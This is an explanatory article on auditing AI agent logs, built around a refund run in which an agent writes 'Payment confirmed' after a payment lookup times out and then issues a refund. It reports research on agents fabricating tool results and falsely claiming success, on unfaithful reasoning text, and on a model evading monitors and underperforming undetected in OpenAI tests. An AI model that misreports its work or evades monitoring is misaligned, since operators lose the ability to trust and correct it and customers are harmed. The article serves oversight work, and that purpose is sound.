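LR = P(match given read) / P(match given guessed)

To account for the match, the reviewer multiplies the earlier odds that the agent read the record by this ratio. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds.

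Suppose an agent reports the exact total of an order, and the operator wants to know whether it read the order record. An agent that read the record would copy the total correctly, say, 98% of the time. An agent with no other clue can do no better than guess the most common total. If that total accounts for 0.2% of the shop's orders, a correct answer is at least 490 times as likely from an agent that read the record as from one that guessed (0.98 / 0.002). A reviewer who began with even odds should now be about 99.8% sure that the agent read the record.

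Now suppose the agent correctly reports an order as "paid" in a shop where 95% of orders are paid. An agent that read the payment record would almost always get this right, but one that always guesses "paid" would be right 95% of the time. The match is very weak evidence of reading, because it is only about 1.05 times (1 / 0.95) as likely if the agent read the record as if it guessed. If reading and guessing seemed equally likely beforehand, the match raises the probability of reading from 50% to about 51%.

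The ratio also depends on which two explanations the reviewer compares. The 128.40 in L6 is strong evidence that the agent had read the order in L3. Customers normally pay the order total, so an agent that copied the figure from L3 would have written the same amount as one that read a payment record, and the match is no evidence that the agent had read such a record. The calculation for a guess assumes that the agent had no other clue to the amount. If the customer had mentioned it in an email, a match would be much weaker evidence that the agent had read the order.

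The payment provider's records may later show that the customer did pay for order 4417. L6 would then be true but still a guess. The distinction matters to the operator because the agent will do the same thing on other orders. If it writes "Payment confirmed" whenever the lookup times out, then out of 1,000 such orders it will be right about 950 times and refund about 50 that nobody paid for. A review that checks only whether the statements were true would score this agent at 95%.

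### Planted marker values

An operator can make a lucky guess practically impossible by putting a unique, meaningless value in the material beforehand and checking whether the agent repeats it. The shop could create a test order whose payment record contains a random reference of eight letters and digits, and ask the agent to report the reference along with the payment status. There are about 2.8 trillion such references, so if the right one appears in the answer, the agent almost certainly received that part of the record.

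An operator can also place markers near the beginning, in the middle and at the end of a document to see where it was truncated. A new marker in each version of a file shows whether the agent received the current version or a cached copy.

A marker that doesn't appear proves much less, because the agent may have read it and left it out, especially if the task gave no reason to mention it. One of Gurram's experiments suggests how often this could happen. Gurram replaced a value in the agent's first tool call with a wrong one, such as another city, and let the agent continue with the result. When the altered call ran without error, the wrong value appeared in only 22.1% of the answers. The change evidently influenced many more, because the error rate in these runs was 71.0%, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. If a planted marker appeared equally rarely, its absence would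 have a likelihood ratio of about 0.78, which is very weak evidence that the agent didn't read it. Asking the agent for the marker directly should raise the rate, but would also make the task slightly different from the one the agent does in production.

The marker should also be neutral. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with false results from a web search, a second model and a program for running code. On average, the agents adopted the false content in more than a third of cases for every tool, and in 68.0% for web search. Some passed it on even after questioning it or stating the correct answer in their reasoning text. An agent might also read false content and reject it, and a log of the final answer alone would then make it look as if the agent had never received it. A meaningless reference code avoids this, because the agent has no reason to doubt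 it.

Markers cover only the passage that contains them. If the random reference also appears in a file name or a search index, the agent can report it without opening the record. Markers also can't help with a run that has already happened, so for order 4417 the operator has to rely on tracing.

### Which links a log records

A marker in an answer shows that content passed from a record to the output, but not that the record justified or changed the answer. In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues define nine relations between the parts of a run and group them by the kind of evidence that establishes them.

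| Family | Relations | What establishes them | Example from the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, Generate, Update | What the harness recorded | The call in L2 generated the result in L3 |
| Content derivation | Derive | Whether one text is a transformation of another | The amount in L7 derives from L3 |
| Semantic support | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Reading both texts | "Queued" in L8 contradicts "has been paid" in L9 |
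| Causal dependence | Trigger, Depend-on | Usually a test of what would have happened otherwise | Whether the timeout in L5 led to the claim in L6 |

"Use" is broader than "Depend-on". If a harness gave the model ten documents, the log can show that the step used all ten, but the output may depend on one of them or on none. Finding out which documents mattered, if any, requires a further test, such as rerunning the step with a changed input.

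Wang and colleagues also classify each link by its origin. An instrumented link comes from the harness, an inferred one from a person or model that examined the run afterwards, a derived one from a program that computes it from other links, and a declared one from the agent itself. Declared links are the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use. In the refund run, the link between L2 and L3 would be instrumented, while every label in the tracing table is inferred. If L11 had cited L5 as its proof of payment, that link would be declared, and anyone who opened L5 would see that the citation was false. An audit that reports a single accuracy figure for all these links hides the differences between them.

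Basu's system combines declared and instrumented links. The harness gives each tool call a receipt that records a fingerprint of the output, the number of results and the main facts. It signs the receipt with a key that the model doesn't have. The model tags each claim with a category and a receipt number, and a program checks the claims against the receipts. In Basu's tests, 85% to 92% of responses contained the tags, depending on the model, and the system treated the others as having no basis. On 1,800 constructed responses in four languages, it detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. However, Basu inserted the errors, and made each false tool reference by adding a call number that didn't exist, which a program can detect by looking up the number. L6 contains no call number, so it would be harder to catch.

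### How often agents report work they did not do

Transluce, a research organisation, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and reported in April 2025 that it often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so, and defended the claim when testers questioned it. A newer model has done something similar. According to Forkast, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a case in which the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. This single incident doesn't show how often the model makes such false claims.

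Gurram measured how often agents received no tool output but still asserted a result or an action in their answers. The share of runs ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and one small open-weight model to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, another open-weight model. These are lower bounds, since the counting rule missed about a third of the cases identified by a model acting as judge.

The harness contributed to most of the fabrication as much as the models did. In 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs with no executed tool call, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without executing the request, so the answer described the result the model expected. One model issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. The models are also old by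 late-2026 standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The pattern is still worth looking for, because the log of such a run contains a tool request with no matching result.

People can miss this too. Three annotators in the same study judged 100 answers against short descriptions of the task. The scoring program could check 85 of those answers, and it disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. In eight of those 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result, which the annotators accepted.

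An agent's claim of success can also be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' final statements with the state of the test environment in more than 11,000 runs from two benchmarks. On the customer-service benchmark, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs when only the agent could act on the system, and in 3% of failed runs on telecom support tasks, where the user could act too. Models used as judges were poor at detecting these false claims because they relied on confident closing language. The three short statements of completion in L11 are written in that style.

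In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tool calls were readable for two of the coding agents, and both ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 cases across its agents in which the final message claimed more than the work supported, so running a check doesn't guarantee an accurate report. Its count of file reads was less reliable than its count of tests. For one of the agents, the program that processed the transcripts marked the rules file as read in 36 steps where no such file existed.

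The experiment closest to the situation in L5 and L6 is in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026). The researchers forced a model to call a tool that always returned a result without a usable value. Their main analysis covers 688 questions about invented company systems, such as what an account's balance was. With a typical company prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 97 of them (14.10%) dishonestly. In 96 of those answers it presented a value that the result couldn't support, and in the other it gave a false reason for withholding the value. The researchers also counted an answer as a fabrication if it passed on an unusable result without a warning, for example by giving the balance as "#Zx!!" because the tool had returned that. Value tracing would label such an answer "found", which is another reason to read each match in context.

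The rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported its failure. When the result had the status "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, compared with none of 86 when the tool reported a timeout as an error. Zero out of 86 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which could mean several bad refunds a day at a large shop. The experiment also used one main model, simulated tools, and a judge from the same model family whose labels the team checked on only 30 answers. Even so, it gives the operator a reason to check how the tool reported the timeout in L5, which shows the word "timeout" and no status field. If the tool sent that word as ordinary text with the status "ok", an unsupported claim like L6 becomes much more likely, and the tool needs fixing.

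Sethi and colleagues also tried instructing the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The line is also a useful record, since more than 99% of the answers marked FAILED were honest reports of the failure, while nearly half of those that omitted the line contained a fabrication. Every lookup in the experiment returned an unusable result, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would write FAILED after a lookup that had worked.

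## What logs show about the agent's conclusions and reasons

Tracing the values in L6 showed that no record confirmed the payment. It didn't show why the agent wrote "Payment confirmed" and then issued a refund, which the operator needs to know to prevent another such refund. To find out, the operator has to distinguish three things. The stated conclusion is what the agent reports as true, such as "Order was paid" in L11. The stated reason is what the agent gives as its basis for a conclusion or an action. The actual cause is whatever in the context and the model's computation led to that output rather than another.

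The log contains the agent's stated conclusions and reasons. L6 is both, because it reports a payment and also appears to justify the refund call that follows in the same reply. The log doesn't show what actually caused the model to write L6, and several causes are possible. L3 gives the order's status as "shipped", and shops usually ship after payment, so the model may have inferred that the order was paid for. The instruction in L1 may have made a refund look like the expected outcome. Or the model may have treated "timeout" as unimportant. Each of these could produce the same eleven lines but would need a different fix.

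TianPan.co's *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason*, a practitioner's blog post, describes the reverse case, in which a support agent refuses a refund. The trace contains the order history, the policy text and the final message, but not how the model weighed the history and the policy. Engineers often overlook this gap because they fill in a reason as they read, and another reader of the same trace may fill in a different one.

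### Access to reasoning text

Many current models write reasoning text before they answer and between tool calls. In the refund run, the text after L5 might have read "the lookup timed out, but the order shipped, so it must be paid", which would have given the operator a good lead. Whether an operator can log this text depends on the provider. The table is based on Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Google's *Gemini thinking* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

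| Provider | Most that an operator can read | What arrives by default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary | On current models, an encrypted copy of the reasoning and no summary |
| OpenAI, hosted models | A summary | No summary |
| Google, Gemini 3 and 2.5 | A summary | No summary |
| DeepSeek | The full text | The full text |

Operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can also keep everything, including the model's full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on that reasoning from the company's open-weight model, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer it.

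The encrypted copies let a model continue its earlier reasoning in the next request. An operator who stores these copies can show that the model produced some reasoning but can't read it. Anthropic has no setting that returns the original text.

A summary of an agent's reasoning is weaker evidence than the original text. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, so a phrase in the log may be that model's wording and not the agent's. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but they may leave out a passing remark about a timeout, even if the agent's decision to issue a refund depended on it.

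L6 could be a summary. Several current Claude models can write a progress update before a tool call, a short note that tells the person watching what the model has found and what it will do next. "Payment confirmed, 128.40", followed by a refund call, fits that description. The operator receives only a summary of the note, so "confirmed" might not be the agent's own word. With the setting that returns all summaries, the operator also can't tell a progress update from a summary of reasoning, so the harness should record which setting was in use.

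An empty reasoning field doesn't prove that the model acted without reasoning. The provider may have withheld the text by default, or the summary may have failed. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault in which three GPT-5 models returned empty summaries under one setting. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens separately, so an operator who logs that number can at least tell whether the model reasoned when the text is missing.

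### Experiments on whether reasoning text names the cause

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it accurately reflects the factors that produced the answer. A common test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

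Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), both models frequently left out the factor that had driven their answer, and the rate of faithful reasoning was as low as 25% for some types of hint. A follow-up by Young (2026), which used 12 open-weight models and six types of hint, found a gap between how often the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning text and in their final answers. A log that keeps only the reasoning text or only the final answer can therefore miss an admission. Young searched for keywords related to the hint, which is a rough measure because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

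An older method alters the reasoning text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted error in a key step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The work that *Lie to Me* reviews suggests that faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as with the model, so an operator can't apply a single faithfulness score to all of a model's logs.

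Models also give unfaithful reasons without planted hints, which matters because quiz questions with planted hints are unlike a production agent's work. TianPan.co describes a 2025 study that asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a fluent justification each time. At least one justification had to be wrong, and the model had apparently fitted it to an answer it was already going to give. Smaller models did this in more than 10% of cases in some tests. Frontier models did it far less often, but none avoided it entirely.

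However, one study that *Lie to Me* reviews found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than comparable models without a reasoning stage. The study used only one kind of hint, an opinion attributed to the user, on one set of exam questions.

### GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning text can detect what the model is doing. It differs from faithfulness because accurate reasoning text can still omit a fact that a monitor needs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, the technical safety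 document, which describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In those tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside text on an unrelated subject, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. If those flags depended on reasoning text, part of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, although OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra.

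The results matter even to a shop that has no reason to think its refund agent is evading anybody. Deciding whether a timeout confirms a payment takes hardly any reasoning, and OpenAI's reassurance is weakest for such tasks. A model can make that decision without writing anything about it.

The trend may continue. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

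### How far an operator can rely on it

The main argument for reading reasoning text is what it has already revealed. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI credits monitoring of reasoning text with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, and that several of them co-wrote a 2025 paper calling such monitoring valuable but "fragile". Since Astra, OpenAI has continued to monitor complete runs internally, including the reasoning text, and has added misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. It also says that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning. OpenAI's good experience doesn't transfer directly to its customers, because it can read the full text while they get a summary at most.

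When someone investigates a single run, a mention of the suspected cause in the reasoning text can be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a model mentions a factor in 25% of the cases where that factor drove its decision, as in the worst hint results, and in 5% of the cases where it didn't (the 5% is invented for this calculation). Suppose also that an operator initially thinks it equally likely that "shipped" did or didn't cause the refund. If the text mentions the shipping status, the probability that it caused the refund rises from 50% to about 83% (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05)). If the text doesn't mention it, the probability falls only to about 44% (0.75 / (0.75 + 0.95)).

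It makes sense to log reasoning text where the provider supplies it and to follow up on what it contains. A sentence like "the lookup failed, but I'll assume it was paid" would be nearly conclusive evidence that the agent acted on an assumption. But reasoning that looks sound is weak evidence that the agent acted for a proper reason, and an operator shouldn't offer it to a customer as proof.

### Changing one input and running the agent again

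An operator can test a suspected cause without relying on anything the agent wrote about itself. In a counterfactual test, the operator changes one input, reruns the agent many times with and without the change, and compares how often the agent makes the same decision. For example, if the shop suspects that the agent inferred the payment from the word "shipped" in L3, the shop can change that word and compare the runs.

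1. Rebuild the context as it stood just after L3. This includes the standing instructions and tool definitions, which L1 to L11 don't contain.
2. Replace the tools with stand-ins. The payment lookup always returns the recorded timeout, and the order lookup returns L3. The refund tool notes the request and ends the run without moving any money.
3. Decide in advance what to count, here whether the agent requests a refund.
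4. Run the agent 200 times from the original context.
5. Change "shipped" to "awaiting dispatch", both in the context and in the order lookup, and run the agent another 200 times.
6. Compare the two rates.

Say that the agent requests a refund in 62 of the 200 original runs (31%) and in 8 of the 200 altered runs (4%). The difference is 27 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between repetitions of the test, is

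√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.036

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 20 to 34 points (the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors), so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

In the same reruns, about 31 in 100 runs with "shipped" end in a refund, compared with about 4 in 100 with "awaiting dispatch". So at most 4 of those 31 refunds would have happened anyway, and at least 27 (87%) depended on the shipping status. If the reruns resemble the original run, the refund of order 4417 probably depended on it too.

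This still doesn't show how the status affected the refunds. An agent might refund unshipped orders less often because it treats cancellation as the right procedure, which has nothing to do with payment. The shop could also count how often the agent writes that somebody has paid. If that claim and the refunds both become rarer, the better explanation is that the agent was inferring payment from shipping.

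Finding the cause, even with a perfect counterfactual test, wouldn't justify the refund either, because "Payment confirmed" would still have no support. Wang and colleagues use the term "attributable hallucination" for content that comes from a source that doesn't support it. The 128.40 in L6 comes close to this.

### What limits the test

The first difficulty is that a model picks each word partly at random. In the example, 69% of the unaltered reruns don't end in a refund, so an operator who changed one word, reran the agent once and saw no refund would have learned almost nothing. Ten runs of each version aren't enough either. If the change made no difference and three of the 20 runs ended in a refund, all three would come from the same version about 21% of the time.

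Operators generally can't reduce the randomness. Anthropic's current models reject any request that changes the settings for it, while DeepSeek accepts those settings in thinking mode but ignores them. DeepSeek's approach is more misleading because the operator's records would show a setting that had no effect.

Providers also restrict edits to earlier parts of a conversation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, if an operator rewrites an earlier tool result, OpenAI removes the reasoning that came after it. On several of Anthropic's current models, such an edit can cause an error. Anthropic lets affected customers drop the reasoning blocks, but then the model doesn't see them. If the shop had kept the run up to L5 and edited only L3, the altered version would have lost any reasoning between L3 and L4, while the original kept it. The comparison would then have tested both the edit and the loss of reasoning.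 Starting both versions just after L3 avoids this, because the model then writes all the later reasoning afresh.

An outside auditor who repeats the test from a separate account may be unable to give the model all the earlier reasoning it had in the original run. OpenAI removes reasoning that another organisation's account produced, and the reasoning blocks of some Claude models work only in the original account or one linked to it. The operator can run the test under the auditor's supervision, or both can agree to leave earlier reasoning out of every rerun.

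By the time somebody asks about a decision, the operator may have changed the prompt and the provider may have replaced the model. The reruns then show how the new configuration behaves. The refund rate in the unaltered runs gives a partial check. If none of the 200 had ended in a refund, the shop would have to conclude that the original refund was rare or that its reconstruction differs from the original in some important way.

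The outside world is the hardest part to restore. The real payment lookup might work today, and the real refund tool would pay the customer again, so the rerun uses stand-ins for both. But the agent may also do something new in a rerun, such as searching the customer's emails for a receipt. The log has no result for that search, so the operator has to invent one or end the run there, and either choice affects the rates.

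A test that shows no difference can also mislead. If the shipping status and the wording of L1 were each enough to cause a refund, changing either one alone would have no effect, and the operator might wrongly rule out both as causes.

### Making the agent state its grounds first

A decision record is a short, structured statement that the agent has to produce before the harness executes an action. TianPan.co recommends that it contain the decision, the main factors, the rule applied and its version, the facts retrieved, the agent's confidence, and the alternatives it rejected. For the refund in L7, it might look like this:

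| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refund 128.40 on order 4417 |
| Rule | L1: refund only if the order was paid |
| Ground | Payment confirmed |
| Evidence | L5 |
| Alternative rejected | Try the payment lookup again |
| Origin | Statement by the agent |

Asking the model for its reason before it acts has a modest advantage, because that reason could have influenced the action, unlike one given afterward. But the refund may already be settled when the model starts to fill in the record, and the model may then give reasons that fit, as with the two justifications for opposite answers. TianPan.co accepts this and advises operators to label such reasons as the model's own report.

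The record is more useful as something to check. In the example, it cites L5 as evidence of payment, so the harness can open L5 before executing the refund, find a timeout instead of a payment, and stop. This check works whether or not the stated reason was the real cause. It fails if the harness checks only that the agent filled in the field, because "Payment confirmed" would pass.

Separate fields are also much easier than free text to search across many runs. The shop could list every refund whose evidence entry points to a failed lookup, or check whether a certain reason became more common after a change to the prompt. Recording the fields uses extra tokens and delays each action, and someone has to design them, so a shop might ask for records only before refunds and other actions that are hard to undo.

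TianPan.co's advice is based on practice, not on an experiment showing that decision records improve or explain decisions. In the nearest test, by Sethi and colleagues, requiring a line on whether the retrieval had worked made dishonest answers much rarer. That benefit may not extend to full decision records, which require judgements about rules and alternatives rather than a single fact. Still, the result suggests starting with a field for the status of each lookup that the action depends on.

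Several current Claude models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, and a refusal mid-run could delay a legitimate refund. Operators should instead ask the model for the rule, the evidence and the decision, and look in the reasoning summary for how it reached that decision.

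## How format mismatches produce false findings

A shop that processes thousands of orders can't read every run by hand. To find every refund that followed a failed payment lookup, it needs a parser, a program that extracts fields from a log. A parser assumes a particular schema, meaning the names of the fields, their types, and how they nest. If the log uses a different schema, the parser may extract nothing and still finish normally. The shop then receives a report of zero failed lookups and has no reason to doubt it.

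### How missing data becomes a zero

Suppose the shop wants to count failed tool calls. Its parser counts a call as failed if the call's "error" field contains anything. After an update, the harness writes its errors to a field named "error.type" instead. Failed calls now lack an "error" field, just as successful calls always have, so the parser counts every call as a success.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 calls. Services that use the old schema made 700 of them, and none failed. Services that use the new schema made the other 300, and 30 failed. A parser that reads only the old schema reports a failure rate of 0%. The true rate is 3% (30 / 1,000), and the rate among calls in the new schema is 10%.

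The usual statistical safeguards don't help here. If an operator sees no failures in *n* independent calls, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 700 calls that limit is 0.43%, about a seventh of the real rate. The calculation assumes that the 700 calls are a fair sample of all 1,000, but the parser missed the calls from updated services, which may fail more often.

If the parser had also counted the calls it couldn't parse, the operator could have calculated upper and lower limits for the failure rate. With *N* calls, *f* failures found and *u* calls not parsed, the true rate lies between *f*/*N* and (*f* + *u*)/*N*. In the example, the range is 0% to 30%, which is too wide to be useful, so the operator should fix the parser before reporting a rate.

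A gradual update can also create a false trend. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 5% while the shop moves its services to the new schema one at a time. Once the updated services make 30% of the calls, a parser that counts all calls but recognises only old-style failures reports a failure rate of 3.5%. The reported rate falls to 2% when they make 60% of the calls, and to 0% when every service has been updated. The shop may conclude that the update made its agents more reliable.

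A parser that misses records of failures makes the agent look better than it is, while one that misses records of approvals can make the agent look as if it ignored the rules. In both cases, the correct finding is that the parser could not read the records.

### Names, nesting and types

Renamed fields are the simplest mismatch. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists several fields that the standard has withdrawn.

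| Old field | Content | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.system | The provider of the model | gen_ai.provider.name |
| gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens | Tokens sent to the model | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens |
| gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens | Tokens the model produced | gen_ai.usage.output_tokens |
| gen_ai.prompt | The text of the prompt | No direct replacement |
| gen_ai.completion | The text of the reply | No direct replacement |

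Translating the field names may not be enough, because the values can change too. The old provider field identified the company xAI as "xai", and the new one uses "x_ai". A parser that reads the new field but still searches for "xai" will report that the shop never used xAI.

A parser can also find the right field but apply the wrong definition. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the number of input tokens should already include tokens served from a cache, so a cost report that adds the cached tokens again will overstate the agent's token use.

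Changes in nesting affect several fields at once. According to a review of the conventions by the database company Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry originally recorded each message as a separate event. Long conversations produced so many events that the events were hard to search and connect. Version 1.37 replaced them with three fields that contain the instructions, all the input messages and all the output messages. A parser that counts message events finds none in the new format.

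A partial fix can produce the opposite error, because the input field of every model call repeats the earlier messages. In the refund run, the five model calls received 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 entries. A parser that adds these up will count 27 entries instead of ten and report that the person gave the instruction in L1 five times.

Some mismatches concern the type of value. L7 has an argument for the refund amount. The harness can log the arguments as structured data, with an "amount" field containing 128.40, or as a single string with no separate fields. The conventions recommend structured data but allow a string on spans where the software doesn't support structure. An older version of OpenTelemetry's conventions, 1.27.0, recommended strings for prompts and completions. A parser that looks for an "amount" field in a string finds nothing, so the shop's report may put its total refunds at 0.00.

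If a log stores structured data as a string, the parser can convert it back as long as the string is complete. But recording software may truncate messages before saving them, which usually removes the closing brackets and makes the conversion fail. A parser that ignores the failure loses the whole message, including the part that was saved.

### Lines, times and repeated entries

Many parsers treat each line of a file as one entry, so they split any entry that contains a line break. If the harness writes "HTTP 200" on one line of L8 and "queued" on the next, the parser may keep the first line and discard the second as unrecognised. The shop's report will then list the refund as successful, with no sign that it was still queued.

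Production logs are more likely to cause format mismatches than the logs researchers use to test parsers. *DeLog* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared four public test logs with four from the cloud service of ByteDance, a Chinese technology company. Entries averaged 86 to 139 characters in the public logs and 1,262 to 2,291 in ByteDance's. Modern cloud logs also mix formats and include error reports that run over many lines. The paper cites an earlier study in which the accuracy of Drain, a popular parser, fell from 0.867 on the usual tests to 0.692 on production logs with mixed formats.

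Time zone differences can mislead an operator who compares two records. Suppose the shop's harness logs L7 at 14:02 in Berlin summer time without naming the zone, and the payment provider logs the refund at 12:02 in Coordinated Universal Time. A search of the provider's records within ten minutes of 14:02 misses the refund, so the shop may conclude its request never arrived, or match L7 to another customer's refund.

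Small differences in timestamp format can also cause false findings. Yu and colleagues found that some log compressors store digits as numbers, so "09 12:23:43" comes back as "9 12:23:43". A parser that requires two digits at the start will skip the restored entry. If the first number is the day of the month, the parser will skip every entry from the 1st to the 9th.

Streaming can duplicate log entries. Many providers send a model's reply in small pieces so that users can watch it appear. A harness may log the pieces as they arrive and then log the complete reply as well. A parser that treats both as separate replies will count two refund requests when there was only one, L7.

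The safest way to remove such duplicates is to compare the call identifiers. Comparing only the tool and the amount is risky, because an agent that never received a reply may have requested the same refund twice. The parser would then delete the evidence of the second request.

### When a tool result counts as a human instruction

Conversation logs usually give each message a role, but formats differ in the role they give to tool results. In OpenTelemetry's example of a question about the weather in Paris, the person's message has the role "user", the model's has "assistant", and the tool result has "tool". Other formats have no role for tools, and the harness returns the result inside a user message, so "user" doesn't necessarily mean that a person wrote the text. Anthropic's Messages API has worked this way, but providers revise their formats, so an operator should check the current documentation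 before writing a parser.

The table shows what happens when a parser built for the format with a tool role reads the refund run in the other format.

| Entry | Actual source | Role in the log | What the parser counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person | user | Human instruction |
| L3 | Order lookup | user | Human instruction |
| L5 | Payment lookup | user | Human instruction |
| L8 | Refund tool | user | Human instruction |
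| L10 | Email tool | user | Human instruction |

The parser counts five human instructions and no tool results. Its output wrongly implies that the agent read no results from the four tools it called, and that a person told it the order had shipped and came to 128.40. The log contains every entry with its correct text, and the parser misread only the labels.

The error also affects any check that uses these counts. If the shop traces the 128.40 in L6 back to its source, it will find the figure in L3 and attribute it to a person. If the shop requires a person to reply before each refund, the run will pass, because the last "user" message before the refund call is L5, the timeout. A harmful instruction hidden in a web page or customer email would also appear to come from the user, and the operator might blame the wrong person for what the agent did.

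The opposite mismatch is harder to notice. A parser that looks for tool results inside user messages finds none in a log that records them under a separate role. It correctly counts L1 as the only human instruction, so the report looks plausible apart from the finding that the agent read nothing.

A more reliable parser ignores the role and checks the type of each part of a message. In OpenTelemetry's example, the tool result has the type "tool_call_response" and the same identifier as the call it answers. The parser needs to check every part because one user message may contain both a tool result and something a person typed. Some of the remaining text may still not come from a person, since a harness may insert reminders or files under the user role. To separate those from a person's words, the harness has to record where each piece of text came from.

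### Old and new schemas in the same log

An operator can't assume that all its services switched schemas on the same day, because older recording software keeps its existing format by default. OpenTelemetry asks developers to provide a setting, OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN, that lets an operator select the latest experimental format. The software then writes the new fields instead of the old ones.

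A single service normally writes one version, but a company with several services can have both versions in the same database for months. The 700 old calls and 300 new ones in the earlier example could come from such a transition. Two services with the new setting may also write different versions, because each uses the latest one its recording software supports.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. According to *Moved*, a notice on the OpenTelemetry website, they now have their own repository and the old page is no longer maintained. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August. Because there is no release number to cite, an operator should log the name and version of the recording software with each run.

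Some developers write both the standard fields and their own. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a proposal for a module of the Drupal website software, would add the standard fields and keep the project's own fields until a later release. Old parsers would continue to work, and new ones could rely on the standard names. But each measurement would appear twice, so a parser that accepts both names would have to use only one of the values, because adding them would double the reported token count.

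OpenInference is a competing set of conventions designed for language models and agents. Arthur's *OpenInference vs. OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) explains that both run on OpenTelemetry's tracing system, so an operator can send either kind of trace to any compatible database. But the database doesn't translate between the two formats, so a search for fields that begin with "gen_ai" won't find a call recorded only under OpenInference's names.

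| | OpenInference | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Text of prompts and replies | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the operator turns it on |
| Kinds of step | Separate types for model calls, tools, agents, chains and retrieval | A field that names the operation, such as "chat" or "execute_tool" |
| Role for tool messages | Yes | Yes |

The difference in defaults could mislead someone comparing two agents. Suppose two shops run the same refund agent, but only one traces it with OpenInference. A parser that counts documents read may report that this shop's agent consulted the order and the other shop's agent did not.

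Arthur sells a platform built on OpenInference, so its preference for that format isn't surprising. Its claim that OpenTelemetry lacks dedicated retrieval spans needs checking, because Greptime had listed a retrieval span among the changes in version 1.40 a month earlier, and OpenTelemetry's list of operations includes retrieval.

### How large the errors can be

In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) measured how much a parser can change a result. They retrained a small language model that reads security log entries and describes the threat in each. The model writes its answer as labelled lines, including one for threat type and one for severity. They then scored the same 50 answers with a strict parser and a tolerant one.

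| | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threat type | 0% | 76% |
| Correct severity | 58% | 58% |

The strict parser searched for "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type". The parser ignored capitalization but did not treat a space as an underscore, so it discarded all 50 threat types and the scoring program marked them wrong. It could read "Severity" because that label is a single word. The program finished without an error message.

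The mistake could easily have changed a decision about which model to use. Claude Sonnet, a much larger model, scored 88% for threat type with the tolerant method. The small model was 12 percentage points behind, but the strict parser would have scored it at 0% and put the gap at 88 points.

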